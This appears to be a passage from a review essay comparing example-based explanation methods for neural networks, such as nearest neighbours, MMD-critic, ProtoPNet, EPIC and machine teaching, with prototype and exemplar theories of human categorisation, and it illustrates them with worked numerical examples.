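The training case most similar to an item may not be the one that did most to cause the answer. Poché and colleagues separate similar examples from influential ones, meaning training cases whose removal before training would change the model. In the GCM these are largely the same, since removing the A at 10 would change the answer for item 10.5 more than removing any other member. For networks, researchers estimate influence mathematically, because retraining without each case in turn would take too long. The usual estimate assumes a simpler training problem than deep networks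 have, so its results for them are fragile. Neither kind of example fully explains why a network gave its answer.

Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, avoid the problem by making the neighbours decide. Their classifier for images works in four steps:

1. It finds the training image closest to the new one overall and takes that image's label as a first guess.
2. It selects the few features that carry the most information about whether an image belongs to the guessed class.
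3. For each of these features separately, it finds the training images with the closest value.
4. The most common label among all these images is the answer.

Five features with three neighbours each give 15 votes. Each vote comes from a training image, and the reader sees a region of the new image beside the matching region of that training image.

Sivaprasad and colleagues motivate this method with research on how people compare parts of unfamiliar objects with familiar prototypes. But their "prototypes" are individual training images, which psychologists would call exemplars. The method also differs from exemplar theory because it compares one feature at a time. A large metal spoon matches the large wooden spoons in size and the small metal ones in material, so each of its features has close neighbours even if no stored spoon resembles the whole spoon. The context model avoids this weakness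 by multiplying feature similarities. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that their explanations are sufficient, meaning that two images with the same explanation get the same answer, but the proof assumes that every vote agrees with the first guess.

### Typical cases and their exceptions

A nearest neighbour explains one answer, but someone who wants an overview of a large data set needs a few cases that represent it. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that these are rarely sufficient on their own. Their method, MMD-critic, first picks typical cases as prototypes and then picks criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

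MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of points differ. Given n items and a similarity k(i, j), the method looks for the set S of prototypes that differs least from the whole data. This is the set with the highest value of

J(S) = (2 / n|S|) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(i, j) − (1 / |S|²) Σⱼ Σₗ k(j, l)

where i runs over all the items, j and l run over the prototypes, and |S| is the number of prototypes. The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many items, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

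Category A of the running example illustrates this, with Shepard's rule (c = 1) as the similarity. For a single prototype, the second term of J is always 1, so the best choice is the member with the highest summed similarity to the category. That member is 2, with a total of 1.74, against 1.50 for both 1 and 3 and 1.00 for 10. The prototype is therefore a real member of the category, whereas the average, 4, is not. If a second prototype is allowed, the best choice is 10, which gives a J of 0.18. Adding 1 or 3 gives only 0.13, because both are similar to 2.

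To find criticisms, the method compares an item's average similarity to all the data with its average similarity to the prototypes:

w(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, i) − (1/|S|) Σⱼ k(x, j)

With 2 as the only prototype, w is 0.01 for items 1 and 3 and 0.25 for item 10, so item 10 is the criticism. A reader who sees 2 as typical and 10 as a case that 2 does not cover understands the category better than one who sees its average. In a talk about the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) describes the prototypes as the majorities and the criticisms as the minorities.

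There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the method adds one prototype at a time, always the one that raises J most. The proof that J will reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of its best possible value relies on a condition that Gao (2017) describes. The similarity between any two different items must be at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of an item's similarity to itself, where n is the number of items. For a thousand items this is about one billionth, so the guarantee hardly applies to data in which some items resemble each other. The step-by-step search may still work well in practice.

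The idea of criticism came from statistics, where researchers criticise a model by looking for data it fits badly. Psychologists had similarly found that people who learn a category with a few exceptions remember the exceptions, but Kim and colleagues do not present their method, MMD-critic, as a model of human memory. They tested its usefulness to people in a small pilot study. They also used the prototypes in a classifier that gives each new item the label of its nearest prototype, so the prototypes determine its answers. Outside that classifier, MMD-critic describes the data set and does not explain any model.

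ProtoSelect, a method by Bien and Tibshirani that Poché and colleagues describe, also chooses real cases as prototypes. It places balls of a fixed radius around candidate prototypes and tries to minimise the number of prototypes, the number of cases outside every ball of their own class, and the number of cases inside a ball of another class. With a radius of 1.5 in the running example, a ball around 2 covers 1, 2 and 3, a ball around 10 covers only itself, and a ball around 7 covers all of B. ProtoSelect would therefore choose 2, 10 and 7, provided that the penalty for adding a prototype is smaller than the penalty for leaving a case uncovered. These are the same three points as in the earlier cluster version of the example, but ProtoSelect finds them without averaging.

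### Networks with prototypes built in

The methods described so far choose among cases in a given feature space. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to learn the prototypes and the feature space together. They objected to post-hoc explanations because researchers can easily produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one answer, none of which is the true reason for it. Their network computes its answer from the input's distances to the prototypes.

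For images of handwritten digits, an encoder compresses each picture of 784 pixels into 40 numbers, which are its position in the network's latent space (a feature space that the network has learnt). The network also stores 15 prototypes as points in this space. The score for class k is a weighted sum of the squared distances from the encoded picture z to the prototypes:

score(k) = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ ‖z − pⱼ‖²

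A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities. The weights show that the network works by elimination. One prototype looks like a 0, and its weight for class 0 is −25.66. A picture at a squared distance of 1 from this prototype loses 25.66 points for class 0, while a picture at 0.1 loses only 2.6. The network classifies a picture of a 0 correctly because the other classes lose more points.

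Training minimises a sum of four terms:

cost = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E measures wrong classifications. R measures how badly a decoder, which reverses the encoder, reconstructs each picture from its 40 numbers. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training picture, so a low R₁ makes every prototype resemble some real case. R₂ is the average squared distance from each training picture to the nearest prototype, so a low R₂ spreads the prototypes over all the cases. Li and colleagues set λ, λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.05.

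The network shows a prototype to a reader by passing it through the decoder, which draws a picture. When Li and colleagues removed R₁ in a test on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. The picture therefore represents a point near some real cases, and it is only as trustworthy as the decoder. The task in the car test was to recognise the viewing angle, so colour was irrelevant, and every decoded prototype had the same "average" colour. For that one feature, at least, the prototypes come close to the psychologist's average.

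A class could have several prototypes or share one with another class. Three of the 15 prototypes resembled 6s written in different ways. Another looked like a 2 but had more strongly negative weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) than for 2 (−2.69). The network's accuracy on new digits was 99.22%, against 99.23% for a similar network without prototypes, so using prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this easy task. Li and colleagues cite work on case-based reasoning but no experiments on how people categorise.

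Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, replaced whole images with parts. Their network, ProtoPNet, learnt to tell 200 bird species apart using ten prototypes for each, such as a head or a wing. For each picture, it computes a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches in latent space. If d² is the smallest squared distance between a prototype and any of the 49 patches, the prototype's similarity score is

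g = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The score is high if the part appears anywhere in the picture. In one example, a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for a head of its own species and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. With ε = 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

A final layer adds up the scores. During the first stage of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The next table shows a made-up case with two species and two parts each.

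| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity score | Weight for clay-coloured | Weight for Brewer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.02 | 3.93 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 0.15 | 2.04 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.31 | 1.44 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.5 | 1 |

The clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.93 + 2.04 − 0.5 × (1.44 + 0.98), or about 4.8. Brewer's sparrow scores 1.44 + 0.98 − 0.5 × (3.93 + 2.04), or about −0.6. The scores differ by about 5.3, so the probability of "clay-coloured sparrow" is 1 / (1 + exp(−5.3)), or 99.5%. A reader can follow each step from the similarity scores to the answer.

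ProtoPNet's training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes to minimise classification errors, while pulling some patch of each training picture towards a prototype of its own species and pushing all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage moves every prototype to the position of the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species. Each prototype then matches a piece of a real picture exactly, so no decoder has to draw it. Chen and colleagues reported that decoders fail to produce realistic images for natural photographs. Moving the prototypes can change the network's answers, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct if the moves are small enough and certain other conditions hold. The third stage adjusts the weights of the final layer.

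Chen and colleagues say that their network reasons in a way qualitatively similar to how ornithologists and physicians explain difficult classifications to others. This compares the network with people's descriptions of their thinking, which may not match how they actually think. Exemplar theorists, for instance, do not assume that people are aware of which memories they use.

### Prototypes for finished networks

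Networks like ProtoPNet need special training, so they cannot explain a network already in use. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) provides prototypes for networks that are already trained, without changing their answers. Many image networks end with a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern appears at each location. The network averages each channel over the grid and computes a score for every class as a weighted sum of these averages. EPIC represents each channel by the five training images that activate it most. To explain an answer, it shows these images for the channels that contributed most to the predicted class's score.

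In an ordinary network the five images often have nothing obvious in common, because a channel responds to a mixture of patterns. Borycki and colleagues therefore recombine the channels so that each responds to one pattern. They define a channel's purity for an image as its value at the location where it is strongest, divided by the length of the vector of all channel values there. If there are only two channels, with values 3 and 4 at that location, the first has a purity of 3/5, or 0.6. A rotation that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) raises its purity to 1.

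EPIC learns a matrix U that makes the channels as pure as possible, and multiplies the final layer by the inverse of U to cancel the change. Suppose two channels have values of 3 and 4, and the final layer gives each a weight of 1, so the score is 3 + 4 = 7. If the rotation changes the values to 5 and 0, the weights become 1.4 and −0.2, and the score is still 1.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 0 = 7. EPIC therefore has the same accuracy as the original network, such as 80.8% for a standard network (ResNet-50) on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method that alters the final part of the network, reached 67.8%.

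This guarantee covers only the answers. Any invertible matrix leaves them unchanged, even one that produces useless prototypes. In the example, the original channels contributed 3 and 4, and the new ones contribute 7 and 0. Both pairs add up to 7, so we cannot use the network's score to determine which describes its reasoning. As in a twin system, the five images play no part in the calculation. They illustrate what a channel responds to, and readers have to work out what the images share.

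*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) also does without the training images, for settings such as healthcare where nobody is allowed to look at the original data. An image generator produces the prototypes instead. The method first assigns each channel the class name whose generated pictures activate it most purely. It then alternates between adjusting the matrix U and adjusting the generator's prompts, which are represented as numbers, so that the pictures activate the channel as purely as possible. One penalty keeps the prompts close to the original class names, and another keeps a channel's pictures from all looking the same.

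Borycki and colleagues describe the method as absolutely faithful to the original predictions, which is true for the same reason as in EPIC. The pictures need more caution because they show what the generator can draw, and Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail on concepts outside its training. Because the prompts stay close to class names, a picture may also contain typical details of the class that the channel does not respond to. Pictures that start from the name of a disease are also less likely to reveal an unexpected feature that a network has learnt from its data, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray.

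### What counts as a prototype

Li and colleagues remark that the word "prototype" is overloaded. In psychology it usually means the average of a category's members, and machine learning uses this sense too. Zubek and Kuncheva equate the pure prototype model with the nearest-mean classifier, which assigns an item to the class with the closest average. Snell and colleagues' prototypical networks (2017) average a few examples in latent space to learn a new class quickly. But these networks are designed for accuracy, and the average usually doesn't correspond to a natural-looking image. Systems that have to show something to a reader almost always replace the average with a real case, a part of one, or a picture.

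The table orders the systems by how much of a class they keep, from one summary to every member.

| System | What it compares or shows | How many | Does the shown item help to decide the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-mean classifier | An average | One per class | Yes |
| Li and colleagues' network | A learnt point, drawn by a decoder | 15 for ten digits | Yes |
| MMD-critic | Typical real cases, plus criticisms | As many as the user requests | Only if a classifier uses them |
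| ProtoPNet | Patches of real images | Ten per class | Yes |
| Twin system | The nearest training cases | Chosen from all members | No |
| COMiX | Training images nearest on single features | Chosen from all members | Yes |

EPIC and ProDG do not fit on this scale. Their prototypes represent individual channels, each of which may contribute to many classes, so the prototypes summarise features instead of categories.

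ProtoPNet fits the scale only loosely, because its ten prototypes for a species represent parts of a bird rather than whole birds. In the GCM, a close match with one remembered member is enough. ProtoPNet adds the scores of the parts before turning them into probabilities, which has the same effect as multiplying the evidence from each part, so a bird normally needs to match several. If the males and females of a species look different, its ten prototypes have to include parts of both, and each bird will match only some of them. Ten remembered birds would handle this more easily. The parts are closer to the list of common features that some psychologists call a prototype, except that a photograph represents each feature.

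### Similarity for the network and for the reader

Researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable for three reasons, according to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of networks of this kind: the final layer is simple, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are properties of the calculation, but the third also depends on whether a reader recognises what made the network score the two patches as similar. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) found that readers can fail to recognise this.

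They trained ProtoPNet on the same 200 bird species and then altered the pictures in five ways: shifting the colours, lowering the saturation, lowering the contrast, warping the shapes or smoothing away the texture. They set the strength of each alteration so that, on average, all five moved a picture equally far in latent space. The importance of a characteristic is the original similarity score minus the score after the alteration. If a patch scores 3.0 against a prototype, 1.0 after the colour is changed and 2.8 after the shape is changed, then colour has an importance of 2.0 and shape 0.2.

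One prototype showed the webbed feet of a water bird, but it depended heavily on colour and little on shape. The pictures of other species that scored highest on it had red feet, though a reader would probably have looked for webbed feet. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but colour mattered little to its score, and black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye scored highly. In a third case, the network matched a green patch from a spotted catbird with a patch of a different colour because both had a dotted pattern.

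In all three cases the explanation is faithful in one sense, because the similarity score it shows is the one the network used. It misleads because the picture does not show which property produced the score, so readers rely on their own idea of similarity. In terms of the psychologists' attention weights, the reader and the network compare the same patches but give different weights to their dimensions. Poché and colleagues note the same risk in twin systems. If two similar examples are both red and round, the reader may think that colour matters when the model relied on shape.

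Nauta and colleagues present selected prototypes, so their results show that mismatches occur but not how common they are among the network's 2,000 prototypes. Many of the importance scores matched what a person would expect from the picture. The alterations also overlap somewhat, since smoothing the texture can slightly change shapes.

They also found that, among the 9,000 pairs of prototypes from the same species, 63 were identical and another 93 were nearly so. If an explanation shows two such prototypes, a reader may take them for independent reasons, although the network has counted the same evidence twice.

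Their remedy is to print the importance scores next to each prototype. With 2,000 prototypes and five characteristics, that makes 10,000 numbers for every new picture. Averaging the scores over the training pictures leaves five numbers per prototype, but the average can be wrong for a given picture. For one prototype, shape mattered most on average, but some pictures scored highly on that prototype because of their colour, texture or contrast.

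## From theories of categorisation to the choice of examples

Importance scores can correct a reader's idea of what a network responded to in two patches, but they don't explain why a designer would show her examples in the first place. One justification comes from psychology, and it has four steps:

1. People categorise things by comparing them with prototypes or, in another version, with remembered exemplars.
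2. People understand an explanation better when it has the form that their own minds use.
3. The examples that a system shows reflect what its model did.
4. Designers should therefore show examples of that form.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, make this argument for models that work on tables of data, such as loan applications and patient records. Explanations of these models usually list how much each feature contributed, and they object that such lists make people weigh dozens of numbers against one another. They argue that people classify an object by comparing it with a "mental centroid", an idea they attribute to Rosch, so an explanation that shows a prototype would fit how people already classify.

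Whether the examples reflect what the model did depends on the system, and psychology has no bearing on it, whereas the other two premises are claims about people. ProtoPNet computes its answer from the patches it shows, but the network in a twin system never uses the retrieved case.

### Which form the mind uses

Karolczak and Stefanowski describe the mental centroid as a representative exemplar that captures the central tendency of a category. This confuses the average that prototype theory says people store with the individual cases that exemplar theory says they store. If a person has stored the average of category A in the running example, 4, then a system that shows her a real case, such as 2 or 3, is not showing her what she has in mind. Rosch and Mervis are also a weak authority for the claim, because they had no model of how people process categories.

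In the experiments, prototype models did better early in the learning of large categories, exemplar models did better on rocks, and the two did about equally well on familiar photographs. In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, which compares how people and computers classify images, Mueller (2020) describes the debate as still open. Mueller adds that people also categorise by rules, by theories and by what things are for, and sometimes make up a category on the spot. Mueller considers exemplars better suited to categories with very different members, such as chairs, and to categories whose average describes no member well. If so, a designer would have to choose the form of explanation separately for each category.

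Computer scientists have also been inconsistent about which theory their methods resemble. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) connects nearest-neighbour methods with prototype theory in one passage and with the view that a category is a set of exemplars in another. The second is the closer match, since a nearest-neighbour classifier stores every case without averaging them.

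Another difficulty is that psychologists mostly tested the theories on things people can take in at a glance. Karolczak and Stefanowski accept that nobody can take in a table row with 500 columns this way. A reader has to go through the values one by one and soon runs out of working memory. They therefore prefer prototypical parts, which are small groups of features with limits on their values. Their example, a part that stands for "luxury property", requires an area of at least 250 square metres, a distance of at most 2 kilometres from the centre, and construction in 2020 or later.

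Such a part may explain a model's valuation well, but it is hardly a prototype in the psychological sense. It consists of three conditions that a house either meets or fails, like the rule "all red triangles" in the experiments of Bruner and colleagues. If readers find it easy to understand, that is probably because they are good at using short rules, which is not evidence for either similarity theory. The proposal is also still a plan, as Karolczak and Stefanowski report that no current method can find such parts in tables unless the parts are defined by hand or the method is restricted to one field.

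### Memory and teaching

Even if experiments had established that people store averages, an average might not be the best thing to show them. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell how much the members of a category vary, whereas someone who forms an average from many members has at least seen the variation.

Research on teaching rocks shows that the best method can depend on more than how people store categories in memory. In *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, learning the subtypes helped with dispersed categories and hindered with compact ones, though people presumably used the same kind of memory for both. Meagher, Carvalho and colleagues (2017) found in *Organized simultaneous displays facilitate learning of complex natural science categories* that people learnt igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks better when they studied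 organised displays of many rocks at once. The basic GCM adds up the same similarities whether the rocks appeared together or one at a time, so exemplar theory alone would not have led a designer to this layout.

Ilievski and colleagues hold that people and an AI system can work together effectively if the system's outputs fit human concepts, even when it reaches those outputs differently from people. Although their point concerns models more than explanations, it weakens the case for building a network that compares things with prototypes merely because people might do so.

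Teaching and explaining also have different aims. A teacher knows the right answers and wants the learner to sort future cases correctly. Someone who explains an AI system's output wants the reader to understand why the system gave it, or to judge whether to accept it. A radiologist reading the explanation may know the category far better than the system does. Evidence that a set of examples teaches well is therefore only indirect evidence that it explains well.

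### How defenders reply

Defenders can answer that it doesn't matter which theory is right, since people judge by similarity according to both. Karolczak and Stefanowski give this as their reason for using one word for whole cases and for parts. It is a good answer, because the evidence that people generalise by similarity is much stronger than the evidence for any one way of storing a category. But it only supports showing examples in general, and doesn't help a designer choose between the nearest case and the most typical one.

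Karolczak and Stefanowski also argue that recognising a familiar pattern takes little effort, because it belongs to what Kahneman calls fast, intuitive thinking rather than slow, analytical thinking. A reader could then check most outputs quickly and save her concentration for the suspicious ones. But an easy explanation may also lead her to accept an output too quickly. Karolczak and Stefanowski make the same complaint about lists of feature contributions, which they think can persuade people to accept wrong answers.

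Karolczak and Stefanowski think that when a system's prototype clashes with the reader's own idea of the category, the clash warns her that something is off, interrupts her quick judgement and makes her look closer. Buçinca and colleagues had reduced overreliance on AI with devices designed to interrupt quick judgements, and Karolczak and Stefanowski think prototypes do this naturally. They add that doctors already reason with "illness scripts", mental prototypes of how a disease typically presents.

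However, such a clash depends on how typical the case is, which is a poor guide to whether the system is right. An unusual form of a disease will clash with the doctor's script even if the system's diagnosis is correct. If a patient looks typical of the wrong disease and the system diagnoses that disease, there will be no clash. A novice who doesn't yet know the category has nothing for the prototype to clash with.

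A better argument in the same paper does not depend on theories of the mind. Prototypes show where the training data lie, so the model's prediction for a new case far from all of them may be unreliable. In the running example, the GCM is as confident about item 50 as about item 10.5, but a reader who sees that the closest training case to item 50 is at 10 can tell that its confidence about item 50 means little. This works only if the reader can judge the distance between the two cases, which is easy on a number line but hard with two photographs.

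Karolczak and Stefanowski concede that the claimed cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings. They also criticise the usual evaluations, which computer scientists mostly design on their own and which often measure user satisfaction. The claim that people understand explanations better when they match how the mind represents categories therefore remains a hypothesis, which its supporters have not yet tested in the settings where they most want to use it.

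### The theories as models of the reader

Theories of categorisation also have a use that doesn't depend on this hypothesis. A designer can treat a theory as a model of the reader and calculate what the reader is likely to conclude from a given set of examples. The calculation then determines the form of the examples.

In the running example, A has members at 1, 2, 3 and 10, B has members at 6, 7 and 8, and c and γ are both 1. Suppose an AI system labels a new item at 10.5 as an A, and the reader knows nothing about the categories except the labelled examples the system shows her. If it shows 10 and 8, the members of each category nearest to the new item, the similarities are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 to the A and exp(−2.5) = 0.082 to the B, so she agrees with the label with probability 0.607 / 0.689, or 88%. If it instead shows 3 and 7, the members nearest to the category averages, the similarities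 are 0.0006 and 0.030, and the probability that she agrees is 2%.

The table adds two larger sets of examples and a reader who averages the examples of each category before comparing. It also gives the probability that each reader would call item 2 an A.

| Examples the reader sees | Item 10.5, exemplar reader | Item 10.5, prototype reader | Item 2, exemplar reader | Item 2, prototype reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
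| Nearest members: 10 (A) and 8 (B) | 88% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Members nearest the averages: 3 (A) and 7 (B) | 2% | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| A typical A, the exception and a typical B: 2, 10 (A) and 7 (B) | 95% | 27% | 99% | 73% |
| All seven members | 83% | 5% | 98% | 95% |

With one example per category, the two theories make identical predictions, because the average of a single example is the example itself. The choice between them therefore matters only when a system shows several examples per category. A typical A together with the exception at 10 is an excellent choice for a reader who compares new items with individual examples, but a reader who forms a prototype averages the two to 6 and usually puts item 10.5 in B.

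The table also shows that a good explanation of one answer can mislead readers about how the model classifies other items. The cases at 10 and 8 explain the label for item 10.5, but someone who generalised from them would put item 2 in B, although it is one of A's most typical members. The examples at 3 and 7 give a much better overview of the categories, but a reader who relied on them would misclassify items like 10.

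None of these percentages depends on whether the label is right. If item 10.5 were really a B that the system had misclassified, the reader who saw 10 and 8 would still agree with the label 88% of the time. The problem is worse when the system shows an example from only one category. Suppose the reader adds 0.1 to the evidence for each category, so that she can answer even when she has seen examples of just one. If the system says "A" and shows the case at 10, she agrees 88% of the time. If it says "B" and shows the case at 8, she agrees 65% of the time. Either label gains support merely because the system shows a case with that label. A designer who chose examples to maximise agreement would therefore make wrong labels more convincing as well as right ones.

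The calculation also assumes that the reader attends to the same features as the model. Suppose that the items vary on a second feature, which the model ignores. The A at 10 differs from the new item by 6 on this feature, and the B at 8 matches it exactly. For a reader who attends equally to both features, the new item is at a distance of 3.25 from the A and 1.25 from the B, and her agreement with the model drops from 88% to 12%. Even if she ignored the second feature, a lower sensitivity of c = 0.3 would reduce her agreement to 65%. Anyone who uses a reader model in practice has to estimate attention and sensitivity from people's judgements.

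### Choosing examples for learners

Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used a computer search to find the examples that would best teach a simulated learner. The learner was a GCM with a constant background similarity added to each category's total. They measured its capacity by the response-scaling parameter γ, which they took to reflect how many memories a person retrieves before answering. They took the parameter values for a limited learner from an earlier experiment (γ was about 4.8), and multiplied γ by ten to simulate a learner with nearly unlimited capacity.

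The task was to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. Lines below the midpoint of the range usually belonged to one category and lines above it to the other, but the labels were partly random, so even a perfect learner would be wrong 21.6% of the time. Each training set had 20 lines. The search found that the limited learner does best when the examples form two tight clumps, one per category, far from the boundary. The unlimited learner does equally well with several sets, including two clumps close to the boundary and a set that spreads outwards from the boundary. The table gives the predicted error for these three sets and for randomly drawn examples.

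| Training set | Limited learner | Unlimited learner |
|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread outwards from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random examples | 33.2% | 26.2% |

A made-up case shows why examples far from the boundary help. Let lengths run from 0 to 10 with the boundary at 5, and let c and γ be 1, with no background similarity. A learner who has seen examples at 4 and 6 classifies a line of length 2 correctly 88% of the time, because its distances to the two examples, 2 and 4, are not very different. With examples at 1 and 9, the distances are 1 and 7 and the accuracy is above 99%. For a borderline line of 4.5, both pairs give 73%. The distant pair therefore improves accuracy on clear cases without reducing it on borderline ones. A learner with a γ of 10 classifies nearly every line correctly with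 either pair.

Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people online, each on one of the four sets, and tested them on 60 lines without feedback. People who had seen the distant clumps or the spread set did better than those who had seen random examples, and people who had seen the clumps near the boundary did worst. The limited learner predicts this order. Eyesight doesn't explain why the near clumps failed, because 97% of participants could tell which of the two lines closest to the boundary was longer. Clean labels weren't the whole reason the distant clumps and the spread set succeeded, since the near clumps had clean labels too.

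The gains were modest. In the talk *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) reported test accuracy of 72.5% with the model's chosen set and 69.8% with random examples. If the talk used the same measure as the predictions, the predicted gain for the limited learner was almost nine points. The best set for that learner also did not reliably beat the spread set.

The kind of examples the search found matters more for the designers' argument, which is that if people remember exemplars, they should be shown a varied sample of real members. Using the exemplar model, the search instead found near-identical cases from well inside each category, which look much more like one prototype shown ten times. Even within a single model, then, how people store a category and which examples teach it best are separate questions.

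The distant clumps suit a task in which one cut-off separates the categories. They would fail on categories with exceptions, as the examples at 3 and 7 fail on item 10.5. Rocks are a harder test. *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars* (Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, 2019) used the exemplar model to look for good training examples of rock types, and compared four training conditions. As the model predicted, people classified new rocks much better after seeing a broad range of examples from each type than after concentrated practice on a small set. Rock types vary in many ways at once, so a learner who has studied a few pieces of granite will often meet one that resembles none of them.

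Other results departed systematically from the predictions. Nosofsky and colleagues traced the problem to the feature space, which seemed to place rocks of the same type too far apart. A model that uses such a space underestimates how readily people generalise from one granite to another, and so misjudges how many examples they need. A version with a few extra parameters to correct for this fitted all four conditions far better. But they introduced the correction after seeing the results, and someone choosing examples for a new subject needs it in advance. Nosofsky and colleagues, who subtitled their paper "A work in progress", expect the same limitation wherever researchers build detailed feature spaces for natural categories.

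*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Classification Via Cognitive Theories of Similarity* (Roads and Mozer, 2017) uses a reader model to help people make a decision instead of teaching them a category. A novice sees a new image beside several reference images and picks the best match, whose category becomes the classification. A model of how people judge similarity, including how their attention shifts between features, guides the choice of references. In experiments with rectangles and faces, people who knew nothing about the categories reached high accuracy. This method is closer to explanation by example than a training course is, since the person judges one new case by a few old ones. Unlike in explanation by example, though, no AI system shows her a label that might be wrong.

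### What readers expect of the system

Readers of real explanations bring their own beliefs, including what Mueller calls cognitive anthropomorphism, the expectation that an AI system categorises as people do. This expectation misleads them when the system's categories differ from theirs. For example, many image classifiers learnt 1,000 categories that include more than a hundred breeds of dog but no category "dog". Such a classifier labels an unfamiliar dog as a particular breed, and a person may mistake the label's precision for confidence. A prototype picture of that breed would probably strengthen this impression.

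Mueller suggests that designers can change the AI system, the user's knowledge or the interaction between them. Changing the user's knowledge includes training users on examples that mark the system's limits, where it fails in ways people don't expect. The most typical members of a class would be poor examples for this purpose.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned the expectation into a formula and tested it. Their explanations were saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that influenced the answer. The theory has two parts. Without an explanation, people expect the system to answer as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves for each possible answer, and their belief shifts towards the answer whose map is more similar. For an image x and a map e, the probability of answer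 k is

P(k | e, x) = P(k | x) · exp(−λ[1 − sim(e, eₖ)]) / Σₕ P(h | x) · exp(−λ[1 − sim(e, eₕ)])

Here P(k | x) is the expectation before seeing the map, eₖ is the map that people would draw for answer k, and the sum runs over all possible answers h. This is the GCM's choice rule with γ = 1, except that the prior expectation replaces the bias and the reader's own map replaces the remembered members.

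As a made-up example, suppose 20% of people expect the system to call a picture a quill, and the rest expect "toaster". The system's map has a similarity of 0.7 to the map people would draw for a quill and 0.4 to the one for a toaster. With λ = 5, the map is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as probable under "quill" as under "toaster". The share of people who expect "quill" therefore rises from 20% to 53%.

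Yang and colleagues used 89 images, of which a standard network had misclassified 59. One group predicted the network's answer from two options without help, and another did so with a saliency map. Two further groups marked the regions they thought mattered for each option, and their markings supplied the maps eₖ. Without an explanation, people predicted that the network would give the correct label 73% of the time, as the theory's first part implies. The theory's predictions for the images correlated at 0.86 with the answers of people who saw the maps.

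That correlation overstates the support for the theory, because the model starts from the first group's answers, which alone would partly predict the second group's. Stronger evidence is that the full model predicted people's answers reliably better than this starting point alone. It also did better than a version in which the link between similarity and belief did not fall steadily with distance, which supports using Shepard's rule.

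The maps raised the share of correct predictions by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the network was right. The average gain was 8 points, but the network was wrong on two thirds of these images. If the two effects stayed the same for a network that was wrong a tenth of the time, people would on average predict it slightly less accurately with the maps than without them.

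Nobody in this experiment saw examples, so its numbers do not carry over to prototypes or nearest neighbours, but designers can still use its measure. Yang and colleagues scored people on whether they predicted the system's answer, and a designer can compute this score without knowing the correct label. In the running example, the designer would look for examples from which a simulated reader predicts all the system's labels, including the mistaken ones. The set with 2, 10 and 7 does well by this standard if the reader remembers exemplars.

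### The examples that people pick

A reader may also form a view of why she was shown these examples and not others. If she assumes the system picks examples as a person would, it matters how people pick them. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked 24 adults to imagine they were astrobiologists training others to recognise three alien species. Each species formed a continuous range between two different-looking creatures. Participants chose one, two or three members of a species to teach with.

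When choosing one example, people most often picked the middle of the range, but they did so in only 26.4% of trials, and they picked each end in 12.5%. Their single picks were not reliably closer to the middle than random picks. When choosing two examples, they most often picked the two ends, and when choosing three, the ends and the middle. Both sets were much more spread out than chance. People therefore had only a weak preference for a typical example when choosing one, but clearly preferred spread-out examples when choosing two or three.

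Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with rules from machine learning. The first rule picks the members that are individually most similar to the rest, and with several choices it gives near-duplicates from the middle. Another maximises the differences among the chosen members. A third, representativity, picks the set S that gives the highest value of

Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j), with i over all members and j over the chosen set S

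so that every member has something similar in the set. For category A of the running example, the best pair by this rule is 2 and 10, whereas the rule that maximises differences picks 1 and 10. People's choices fitted representativity, alone or combined with difference, better than they fitted either of the other rules. With features from one of the two networks that Qiu and colleagues tried, the combined rule picked the same positions as the most popular human choices for one, two and three examples.

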